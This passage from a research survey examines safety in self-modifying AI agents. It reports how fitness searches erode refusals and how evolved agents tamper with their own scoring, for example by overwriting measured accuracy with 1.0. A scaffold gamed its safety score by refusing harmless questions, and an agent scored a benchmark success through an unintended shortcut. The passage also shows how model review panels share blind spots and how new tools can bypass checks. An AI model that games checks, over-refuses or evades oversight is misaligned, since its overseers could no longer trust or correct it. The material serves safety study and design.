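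total = u(1) + γ × u(2) + γ² × u(3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step under the original function while it tries to win, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped trying. The table compares how three kinds of agent value keeping the original function and replacing it, counting from the next step.

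| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or edited self | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its edited self | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because it counts the easy points it will award itself. Afterwards, it has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its reward, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and may make the edit by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that its edited self would play badly.

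Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent would not change its utility function, but it assumed that the agent edits itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that under this assumption the result holds even for an ignorant agent, which is indifferent to editing itself and so makes no edits.

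Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied a similar model in 2011, in which some actions choose the program that the agent runs next. According to Everitt and colleagues, Orseau and Ring's agents valued the future in a way equivalent to the realistic agent's. Orseau and Ring's 2012 model also lets the environment change the agent, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues leave out.

The proof for realistic agents rests on strong assumptions:

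- The agent always finds the best action.
- It knows what each edit to itself will do.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes editing as such.
- Its predictions about the world do not depend on its edits.

Even then, the agent could tamper with the chess program that reports its wins, since this leaves its utility function unchanged. Goal preservation is a protection only when the original goal is right, because the agent would also preserve a badly chosen goal and resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they had built it to learn its goal gradually, it might switch off the learning.

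### How small errors can grow

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed the agent's choices to fall short of the best by up to ε in total discounted utility. They proved that by step t, the agent may have turned itself into one that loses as much as

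min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

of the utility it could still earn. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows from 0.1 at step 1 to about 1 at step 23, and by step 45 the agent can lose everything.

Discounting causes this growth. At step 1, utility at step 45 has only about 1% of the weight it will have once the agent reaches step 45, so an edit that ruins everything from step 45 on counts as only a small loss. An agent that cannot edit itself has to meet the same standard at every step, which keeps its loss within ε.

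Errors of knowledge do not compound in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. Such an agent never adopts an edit that looks bad under its nearly correct utility function.

These are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model includes no people who notice the decline and correct it. The loss matters to a builder who cares about the long run and uses discounting only to keep the calculations manageable, but it hardly matters to someone who really values the future as little as the agent does.

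### What a fitness filter leaves unprotected

In all these models, the agent judges its own edits, but in most self-modifying code agents, a fitness filter outside the agent judges them. The foundation model may try to keep a safeguard when it writes an edit, but the search builds on whichever variants score well. A realistic agent protects whatever its utility function values, but the filter does not protect a safeguard that the score doesn't measure. Omohundro's argument therefore gives little reason to expect safeguards in the scaffold to survive.

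Suppose that the score ignores a safeguard and that each edit has a probability p of removing it. If nothing restores it, the chance that it survives n edits is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that an edit removes the safeguard | Survives 20 edits | Survives 80 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 20% |
| 6% | 29% | 0.7% |

The lower row could apply if removing the safeguard raises the score, because the filter would then keep more of the edits that remove it. This can easily happen, since asking for confirmation takes time and an evaluator may count a refusal as a failed task. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, states that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". An agent with five separate safeguards, each with a 2% risk of being lost per edit, has only a 13% chance of keeping all five through 20 edits.

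The chance that a safeguard survives depends on the number of edits in a variant's lineage, not the number in the whole run. A search with an archive may make 80 edits while its best agent descends from far fewer, and the builder can recover a lost safeguard from older versions in the archive. The percentages are assumptions, and real edits can also add protections, so experiments are needed to determine whether safety declines in practice.

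### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve in four ways: training their model, storing memories, making or collecting tools, and changing their workflow (the arrangement of steps and model calls). They call the unintended harmful changes that can result misevolution. Only the tool and workflow routes change code. Training changes the model's weights, and storing memories changes text that the agent reads later.

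The workflow experiment comes closest to a self-modifying code agent, because a search edits code and keeps what scores well. The researchers ran AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, with the model Qwen2.5-72B. AFlow started from a single step that wrote an answer and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers then tested the first and best workflows on RedCode-Gen, which asks an agent to write harmful software. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

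The best workflow generated three answers and had the model combine or choose among them. That last step favoured detailed and complete answers, which helps with ordinary programming but also leads the model to pick the most harmful response to a harmful request. The workflow looked harmless and no edit had deleted a safeguard, so a review that only looked for deleted safeguards would have missed the problem.

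In the memory experiment, a coding agent using the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, which means many of the requests it no longer refused did not lead to working harmful code.

Agents also learned bad shortcuts from their memories. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds please customers. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, so the timing of the drop is more informative than its size.

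In the test of the tool route, agents did two similar tasks in a row. An agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere. Across eight models and 25 cases, agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Because the test did not measure safety beforehand, it shows that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but not that they become less safe as they improve. A second test, in which agents had to spot malicious code hidden in public software projects, has the same limitation. The best model refused only 7.3% of these projects.

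For the model route, the researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every case, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that operates a computer also stopped avoiding phishing sites.

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route. They gave the model extra safety training, told the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, told it to check outside tools before adopting them, and added a safety instruction to the step that chose among answers.

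| Route and measure | Before self-improvement | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe responses, 7-billion-parameter model | Above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory: refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools: malicious projects refused, best model | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

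None of the remedies restored the original level in the cases that had one. The tool instruction helped most, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. The researchers also proposed scanning every new tool for vulnerabilities and checking it again before reuse in a new setting, but did not test this.

### Later tests

In a follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still learned harmful shortcuts from memory and reused unsafe tools, and that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. The follow-up comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the original and shares several of its authors, so it is not an independent replication.

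Other groups have found similar effects on the memory and model routes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines cases in which retrieved memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Even harmless memories could do this, because they describe how to get things done. For instance, a memory about lighting something may be dangerous when applied to a household task. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that over 500 steps of self-training, refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps.

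*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save reusable skills, using 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Learning improved performance on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, but those skills led to harm in a new session in only 15, because a skill has no effect until the agent retrieves and uses it. The agents encountered malicious tasks while learning, so this test is harsher than ordinary use.

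There is less evidence about agents that rewrite their own scaffolds over many generations. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched published runs for edits that corrupt how a system runs, scores, selects or records its variants. An example is a line that overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0. The final best agents contained an average of 3.5 such edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs and 5.2 in those of *Hyperagents*. Some were made in the first ten iterations and were still present at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

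The counts are uncertain because a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the searching. In a test with planted edits, the model found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of matching harmless ones. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, although ordinary edits may look less suspicious than the planted ones. The claim that early flaws persist is easier to believe, since descendants inherit code unless a later edit removes it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) also reports that a flaw introduced once can persist through later generations of such agents.

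*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved scaffolds for 20 generations on ability alone and measured safety separately. It found no general decline in safety, and the evolved scaffolds were slightly safer than the starting ones. However, the starting scaffolds were already unsafe, with safety scores between 18% and 41% in a related experiment, so their safety had little room to fall. This result and AFlow's suggest that safety can rise or fall when the fitness score leaves it out, depending on what the search finds.

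### Scoring safety together with ability

The most direct remedy is to reward safety, as AgentBreeder does in its "blue" mode. A model writes new scaffolds, and the system groups them by code similarity. It scores each scaffold on safety and task performance. Within each group, it builds on the Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. To measure safety, a language model judges each scaffold's responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

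Rosser and Foerster ran this search separately with three ability tests: DROP (reading), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They also measured how truthfully and helpfully the resulting scaffolds answered ordinary questions. The safest starting scaffold scored 40.8% for safety and 85.2% for helpfulness.

| Search and evolved scaffold | Ability of safest starting scaffold | Evolved ability | Evolved safety | Evolved helpfulness |
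|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, selected scaffold | 71.4% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU, selected scaffold | 79.2% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA, safest scaffold | 30.8% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 49.6% |
| GPQA, selected scaffold | 30.8% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |

The GPQA scaffold with the highest safety score got that score by refusing questions outside its subject, since a refusal counts as safe whether or not the question is dangerous. Rosser and Foerster caught this with the helpfulness test and selected another scaffold, which was only a little safer than the starting scaffold. They report an average safety gain of 79.4% and say ability was maintained or improved, but on DROP the selected scaffold scored 9.4 points below the safest starting scaffold.

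The measure of safety may also be unstable. One hand-designed scaffold scored 18% for safety in this experiment. In another experiment, which used the same questions but rewarded unsafe answers, the same scaffold gave unsafe answers 46% of the time, which implies a safety score of about 54%.

Scoring safety also lets a search trade it for ability. If the fitness score is the sum of the two, an edit that gains ten points in ability and loses nine in safety still raises the total. A Pareto front keeps the two scores separate, but it also keeps the most capable scaffold as a parent, however unsafe it is.

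### Making safety a condition of acceptance

When a test is pass-or-fail, no gain in ability can make up for failing it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison suggest running safety tests on each version of SICA before it writes the next one. In a design for coding agents that control physical systems, Zhou and colleagues would accept a variant only if it passes separate checks for improvement, safety, the origin of its evidence and compatibility. They compare each variant with its parent under the same conditions.

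Comparing each variant only with its parent can miss a slow decline. If the test allows a two-point drop to account for noise, the score could fall 40 points over 20 accepted edits without any variant failing. The builder can prevent this by also comparing each variant with the first agent, or by setting a fixed minimum score.

A fixed minimum still lets some bad variants through by luck. Suppose a variant must refuse at least 48 of 50 harmful requests. A variant with a true refusal rate of 90% has an 11% chance of passing. If a search produces 20 such variants, the chance that at least one passes is about 91%. As with task scores, larger tests and retests reduce this risk.

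Stricter conditions also reject good changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that save instructions for later use. Under cautious acceptance rules, the share of adopted updates that made the agent worse fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements missed rose from zero to 16.5%. The test used to accept or reject each update matched results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, so the rules made the agents more cautious but not more accurate in judging updates. Average performance improved while severe losses were concentrated in a few runs, which is a reason to apply a minimum score to every variant rather than to the average.

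### Keeping safeguards outside the edit boundary

A safeguard that the agent cannot edit does not erode as in the decay example. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system in which the agent may rewrite its scaffold but not the interface through which it acts, the check that rejects edits outside the scaffold, or the sandboxes. A separate scan looks for reward hacking. The paper recommends the same arrangement for systems in real use, along with a review of the evolved code. Li and colleagues' trusted runtime protects the rules for checking proofs in the same way.

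This works best for safeguards that a program can enforce on every action, such as a ban on deleting files outside a certain folder. The protection holds only if every action passes through the check. If the check covers only the original file editor, an agent that can write new tools could write one that deletes files directly, bypassing the check without changing it. Applying the ban to the delete operation itself, whichever tool requests it, prevents this.

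Other safeguards are harder to separate from the agent. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on its weights and on all the input the scaffold gives it. AFlow left the model unchanged, but its workflow still reduced refusals to 5.6%. The builder can place a fixed filter after the agent to block harmful output, but the filter must recognise harm in forms its designers may not have expected.

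Omohundro doubted that any barrier would hold against a sufficiently capable agent. He argued that if an edit served the agent's goals, the agent would look for a way around the barrier, for example by building a second agent to do what it could not do itself.

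## Isolating, recording and reviewing the changes

Even with a well-protected score and good safety tests, some harmful edits will get through. An operating procedure limits the damage and helps people find and undo the edits. *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* report following most of the steps below, but only recommend some of the others.

### The procedure in order

The operator first puts the agent in an isolated environment to keep a faulty edit from deleting the operator's files or sending data to strangers. Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents limited network access and no way to change the host computer, and the *Hyperagents* containers had no general network access. Isolation does not protect against flaws that cause trouble only after someone installs the agent elsewhere. It is also incomplete, because both systems call commercial foundation models over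 the internet and the operator has to leave that connection open. The operator should restrict the connection to the model service and record what passes through it.

Limits on time, memory, computation and money stop endless loops and excessive spending, but they do not stop an edit that does harm quickly, such as one that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. The whole search also needs a cap, because limits on each run do not limit the total. With a one-hour limit per task, 80 variants tested on 60 tasks each could still use 4,800 hours.

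The third step is to record every edit and score, including the failures. For *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes and results, and published the logs. Such a record lets people trace a flaw to the edit that introduced it and find the descendants that inherited it. Rong He could reanalyse the Darwin Gödel Machine only because its logs were public. But a record does not prevent flaws by itself, and it is unreliable if the agent can edit the code that writes it, as in the hallucination experiment.

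Someone should then review a version before anyone uses it, because review can catch harm that no test measures. The experiments were less strict. Zhang and colleagues monitored code changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the system evaluated its variants without human intervention. They report human oversight throughout the *Hyperagents* experiments, but no one had to approve a variant before it ran or produced descendants. Running variants without approval is defensible in a sandbox, and they did not deploy the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in real development environments.

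An archive lets the operator restore an earlier version of the agent, but restoring old code does not bring back deleted files or recall a message the agent has sent. The earlier version may also contain the same flaw, and the agent's stored notes can reintroduce bad behavior unless the operator restores earlier notes too.

Finally, the operator should write down in advance what will stop the run. The searches in both papers ended after a set number of iterations, but that limit would not end a run early if something went wrong. Sensible stopping conditions include an attempt to change a protected file, a gap in the record, a failed safety test and an unexplained jump in the score. Automatic conditions catch only the problems someone has thought of, so a person also needs a stop command that works without the agent's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part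 of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest, but they did not build one.

*Hyperagents* recommends refreshing the evaluation tasks periodically, although its experiments used a fixed set. It warns that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled tests may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

### Ouroboros

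Ouroboros is an agent that rewrites itself while people are using it, so a bad edit can affect them directly. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes one copy, called Hope, which had been running for 161 days by August 6, 2026. About 3,600 people had dealt with it through chat, voice calls, email and other channels. They can suggest changes, but Hope decides which to make. For example, when people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates.

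A change to Hope's core code takes effect through a commit, a recorded change to the code repository:

1. Automatic checks examine the version number, the size of the code and the handling of private data.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short code that would differ if anyone altered the text.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change against a written constitution. The system cannot record a pass if too few reviewers respond.
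4. The system computes the fingerprint again and cancels the commit if the change is no longer the one the panel read.

The owner chooses how much Hope may edit. The strictest setting blocks all edits to Hope's own repository, the middle one protects the files that govern its behaviour, and the loosest allows changes to those files too, subject to review. The owner also decides whether another model checks each change against the whole repository. The panel consists only of models, and this procedure does not require a person to approve a commit.

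By August 6, the panel had reviewed 1,522 attempted self-edits, and the repository contained 1,085 self-modification commits, 94.2% of them written by the agent. The panel had recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. At that rate, it would have approved about 556 edits over the whole period, but the agent wrote about 1,022 commits. Either the block rate has risen or some commits did not go through a counted review. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not list what the panel rejected, so readers can't tell whether it stopped dangerous changes or only untidy ones.

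The agent does not control the spending cap or the stop command. A supervising program acts on the stop command before the agent processes it, and Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. Isolation was weaker than these controls, since in some earlier benchmark runs the agent worked in the operator's home folder and could leave files on the real desktop. Later runs use separate folders, but the researchers acknowledge that complete isolation requires a stronger sandbox.

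They also tested frozen versions of Ouroboros, with self-editing switched off.

| Benchmark | Ouroboros | Best or matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, after an audit | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| CL-Bench (learning over a series of tasks) | 0.230 | 0.196 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 58.2% | 59.4% |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 78.2% | 78.8% |

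The audit removed one Terminal-Bench success the agent had earned through an unintended shortcut. The comparison agent on that benchmark used a different model, and the three-point lead could be chance. On SWE-bench Pro and GAIA, where both agents used the same model, they scored about the same. A scaffold that has largely written itself can therefore compete with those built by people. But Ouroboros was not compared with its first version or with a version without review, so the scores don't show how much self-editing or review contributed.

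### Whether reviewers can keep pace

An agent can respond to a problem quickly. In one *Hyperagents* run, the agent noted a bad result and, less than three minutes later, noted that it had written a new prompt to correct the problem.

Reviewing all 80 edits from the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run would mean reading 12,000 lines if the edits averaged 150 lines each. The `str_replace` edit added roughly 110 lines, more than half of them tests, and the rival edit made the same file about 160 lines longer. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which draws on research into code inspection, recommends that inspectors cover about 100 to 200 lines an hour and stop after two hours. It also cites Basili and Perricone's measurements of how many errors inspectors find at different speeds.

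| Lines per hour | Hours for 12,000 lines | Errors found per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 240 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 80 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.6 |

At 150 lines an hour, the job would take one reviewer two full working weeks, at far more than the limit of two hours a day. Going slightly faster would save 20 hours but halve the number of errors found. *ReviewRanker* (2023) reports that developers at Microsoft spend about four hours a week on review, so the job would take ten of them. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2018 figure from Google, where the median developer did four reviews a week. The search produces 40 variants a week, so at that rate it would also take ten developers.

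These are rough figures, based on old studies of code written by people. The operator can also reduce the work by skipping the variants that could no longer edit code, which were about half of the total. In a sandboxed search, it makes sense to review only the versions that are about to leave the sandbox. If the chosen agent is the result of ten edits, reading them takes about ten hours.

Hope's operators do not have this option, because each commit changes an agent that people are already using. Hope has averaged nearly seven commits a day, and its code has reached 175,755 lines. Reading all of it once at 150 lines an hour would take about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, which is longer than the 23 weeks Hope has been running.

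Code can arrive faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, they were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
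|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. A self-modifying agent may be harder to supervise, because these developers at least chose what the AI should write.

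*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents make human inspection obsolete. It cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews rarely find deep logic errors and mainly help to spread knowledge and keep code maintainable. This is a good reason not to treat a person's approval as proof that a change is safe. But review is still valuable for spreading knowledge, because whoever decides whether to stop an agent needs to understand what it now does.

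A good track record can make reviewers less careful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers checked drafted briefs, 30% of which had errors. Reviewers who had been told the error rate was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of their briefs went out with a wrong figure. Those who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no errors through.

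The paper's rule allows skipping review after about 3/q audits without an error, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If q is 1%, the rule requires 300 clean audits, because a process with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of passing that many. Eighty clean audits would support a limit of only about 4%. The rule is weaker for a self-modifying agent, since audits of earlier versions may be weak evidence about the current one.

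### What reading single edits misses

A reviewer can approve every edit and still miss what the edits do together. For example, one edit might let the agent run the setup commands in a project's files, which helps it start the tests. Twenty edits later, another might let it download projects from the internet. Each edit is reasonable, but together they allow a stranger's file to run commands on the machine. A lineage of 20 edits contains 190 pairs, and someone reading one edit at a time may not consider any of them. Small losses, such as drops in safety scores, can also add up over many edits.

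The reviewer should therefore also compare the candidate with the first agent. But after ten edits the two could differ by 1,500 lines, and *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes guidance from Google that even 1,000 is usually too many for one review. A list of the candidate's new tools, permissions, network connections and models is easier to check. Razzhigaev and colleagues consider the choice of model especially important, because switching models can change an agent's abilities, refusals and costs while everything looks the same to the user. The list can still omit changes that are visible only in behaviour, such as the drop in refusals with AFlow's workflow.

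### Reviews by other models

Models can read code much faster than people, but several models may overlook the same things. Suppose three model reviewers each miss 20% of harmful edits, and any one of them can block an edit. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of harmful edits get past all three (0.2³). Now suppose 10% of harmful edits are of a kind that none of them can detect, and each still misses 20% overall. If their other mistakes are independent, about 10.1% of harmful edits get through. Adding more reviewers that miss the same kind of edit cannot bring the figure below 10%.

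Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers overlap more in their criticisms than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so AI reviewers were useful additions to a human panel but poor replacements for one. Code review may differ, but Razzhigaev and colleagues also acknowledge that their reviewers can share blind spots with the agent.

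The choice of reviewers can make this worse. Documentation for a May 2026 desktop version of *Ouroboros* describes a panel of three reviewers. For some users with a single model provider, the default panel uses only two different models, one of which is also the agent's main model.

The operator must also control what the reviewers see. Hope's periodic reviews of its whole codebase began to fail because the material had become too long for the model. The agent fixed this by writing code that selects the files most closely connected to the rest. The fix was sensible, but someone other than the agent should check this code because it determines what the reviewer reads. Reviewers may also do better without the agent's account of a change. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which removing misleading descriptions restored models' ability to find faults, but warning the models did not.

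Planting known faults in some edits shows which faults each reviewer misses and whether the reviewers miss the same ones. The results may overstate how well reviewers catch natural faults, since planted ones can be easier to find.

### A checklist for approval

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A list of permitted connections and folders, and a test showing that the environment blocks everything else |
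| Limits | The caps on each run and on the whole search, with actual use beside them |
| Record | The complete log of a variant that the approver picks at random, including its failed edits |
| Score | Results on held-out tasks, and an audit of the highest-scoring variants |
| Safeguards | Results of the same safety tests for the candidate and the first agent |
| Review | Who or what reviewed the changes, how many lines they read per hour, which changes they rejected and why, and which planted faults they missed |
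| Lineage | The full difference between the first agent and the candidate, with a list of new tools, permissions and models |
| Way back | The log of a rehearsal in which the operator restored an earlier version and its stored notes |
| Stopping | The written conditions, the name of the person on call, and the log of a drill that stopped the agent in the middle of a task |

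## How far self-modification could go and how much freedom to allow

Approving one version at a time does not settle how long the process should continue or how much the agents could improve. People who call self-modification "unbounded" may mean that the agent may edit anything, that the process never has to stop, or that the agent's ability has no upper limit. None of these implies the others. A Gödel machine may rewrite all its software, but its run ends after T steps. An agent that makes random edits to all of its code could run forever without improving. Restricting what can be edited does not by itself set a low limit on ability, since Meta Agent Search writes only one function, but that function can contain any program.

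### Gains that shrink and gains that grow

Suppose the first round of self-modification adds 10 units to an agent's ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds the total gain is

10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply 10n if r is exactly 1. With r = 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their sum approaches 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 but never exceeds it. With r at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

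| r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 80 | 128 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | None |

After five rounds, the results for r = 0.95 and r = 1 differ by only five units, which is less than the effect of chance on many of the scores that searches report. A short run therefore cannot show whether a process has a ceiling.

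The model doesn't account for how long each round takes. If the first round takes a day and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds take nearly three years, so progress is slow even with r = 1.1. If each round takes half as long as the last, any number of rounds fits into two days. The value of r could also change, exceeding 1 for a while and then falling as the easy improvements run out.

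Existing experiments provide little evidence about r, mainly because they measure ability with scores that cannot exceed 100%. The evolved agents in *Hyperagents*, for example, gained little in their last 150 iterations. This could be because r is well below 1, or because further gains on the test had become hard to make. Gains also tend to shrink in a search that keeps the best of many attempts, even when its improver never changes, because each new record is harder to beat.

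A useful estimate of r would need a scale with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It would also need equal budgets in every round and several runs of perhaps a dozen rounds each. None of the experiments with STOP, *Hyperagents* and AIDE² met all these conditions.

### What holds back an agent that edits only its scaffold

A better scaffold helps a foundation model use abilities it already has, but replacing the model can improve performance more. An unedited agent with a small open model from 2026 outscored the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on a similar set of SWE-bench tasks. Still, a frozen model sets only an approximate limit on an agent's performance, because the scaffold can call the model many times, check its answers with ordinary code, or solve a task without it, as Gödel Agent did when it wrote a search program for the Game of 24.

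A fixed set of tasks is a firmer limit. If an agent already solves 57 of 60 tasks, an edit can add at most five percentage points, which is less than two standard errors. The fitness filter can then hardly separate good edits from lucky ones.

Evaluation costs more as gains shrink. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of tasks needed to confirm a gain is proportional to 1/gain². If r is 0.8, each round needs 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many tasks as the last. In the earlier example, confirming a ten-point gain took 1,476 tasks. Ten rounds later, the gain would be about 1.1 points, and confirming it would take about 128,000 tasks and cost roughly $750,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices. Less conservative tests would cost considerably less, but small gains would still be expensive to confirm.

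More computers can run many tests at once, but they do not shorten a test whose steps must run in sequence. If a task takes an agent a day, its score arrives a day after the task starts. An agent that takes on longer tasks may therefore need longer rounds.

If agents can also retrain their foundation models, a frozen model no longer limits them, but the other limits remain and some become tighter. Training takes far more computation than editing a scaffold, and a change to the weights can affect every answer, so the evaluator has to test more widely. Fixed tasks still limit what progress the filter can detect. Agents could write new tasks, but the builder would then have to make sure the tasks were not easy or faulty.

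### When self-modification undermines learning

An agent that can change itself without limit may lose the ability to learn reliably. An edit can raise the agent's utility now while weakening the conditions the agent needs to learn from limited data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

Their simplest example is a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any labelling of d + 1 different numbers. A degree-19 polynomial can therefore reproduce the results of 20 coin flips, but it will predict the next flip no better than chance. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its score, every edit looks beneficial, but eventually a good fit is no evidence that it has learned anything.

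The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can produce every possible labelling, which is d + 1 for these polynomials. A family is learnable in the paper's sense if, for any error margin ε and failure probability δ, some fixed number of examples from any source is enough for the learner to come within ε of the family's best rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

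Let G contain every rule that the agent could reach through its own edits. The theorem states:

G is learnable if and only if VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K.

If K is finite, a standard result limits the gap between measured and true error, for every rule in G at once, to about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of examples. Picking the rule with the lowest measured error is then nearly optimal when n is large. If K is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set that G can label in every possible way. The examples the learner has seen leave the other labels open, so no fixed number is enough.

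The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the rule families the agent could reach, taken together. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent free to move among all one-rule families can fit any data.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The examples are independent and come from a source that does not change.
- The error on each example lies between 0 and 1.
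- The agent adopts a change only after proving that it raises its current utility.
- The agent changes one aspect of itself at a time, unless G covers the combined changes.
- Running time does not matter.

Real code agents break some of these assumptions, since they adopt edits without proof and often change several things together. Wang and colleagues also need stronger assumptions to show that an agent would actually destroy its own learnability: the agent's utility must directly reward flexibility, and some edit must always add flexibility without worsening the fit. Even then, the agent loses a worst-case guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks routinely learn much better than worst-case theory predicts.

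For a code agent, limiting the scaffold's length would satisfy the theorem's condition if the model and its randomness stayed fixed. A scaffold of up to 100,000 characters, at eight bits each, allows about 2^800,000 programs, and their VC dimension is at most about 800,000. That bound is finite, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so the resulting guarantee is worthless in practice. Finding measures of flexibility that are both valid and tight enough to use remains an open problem.

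Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The agent may adopt an edit only if

- measured error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required improvement
- the new version stays within a family of limited VC dimension, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data.

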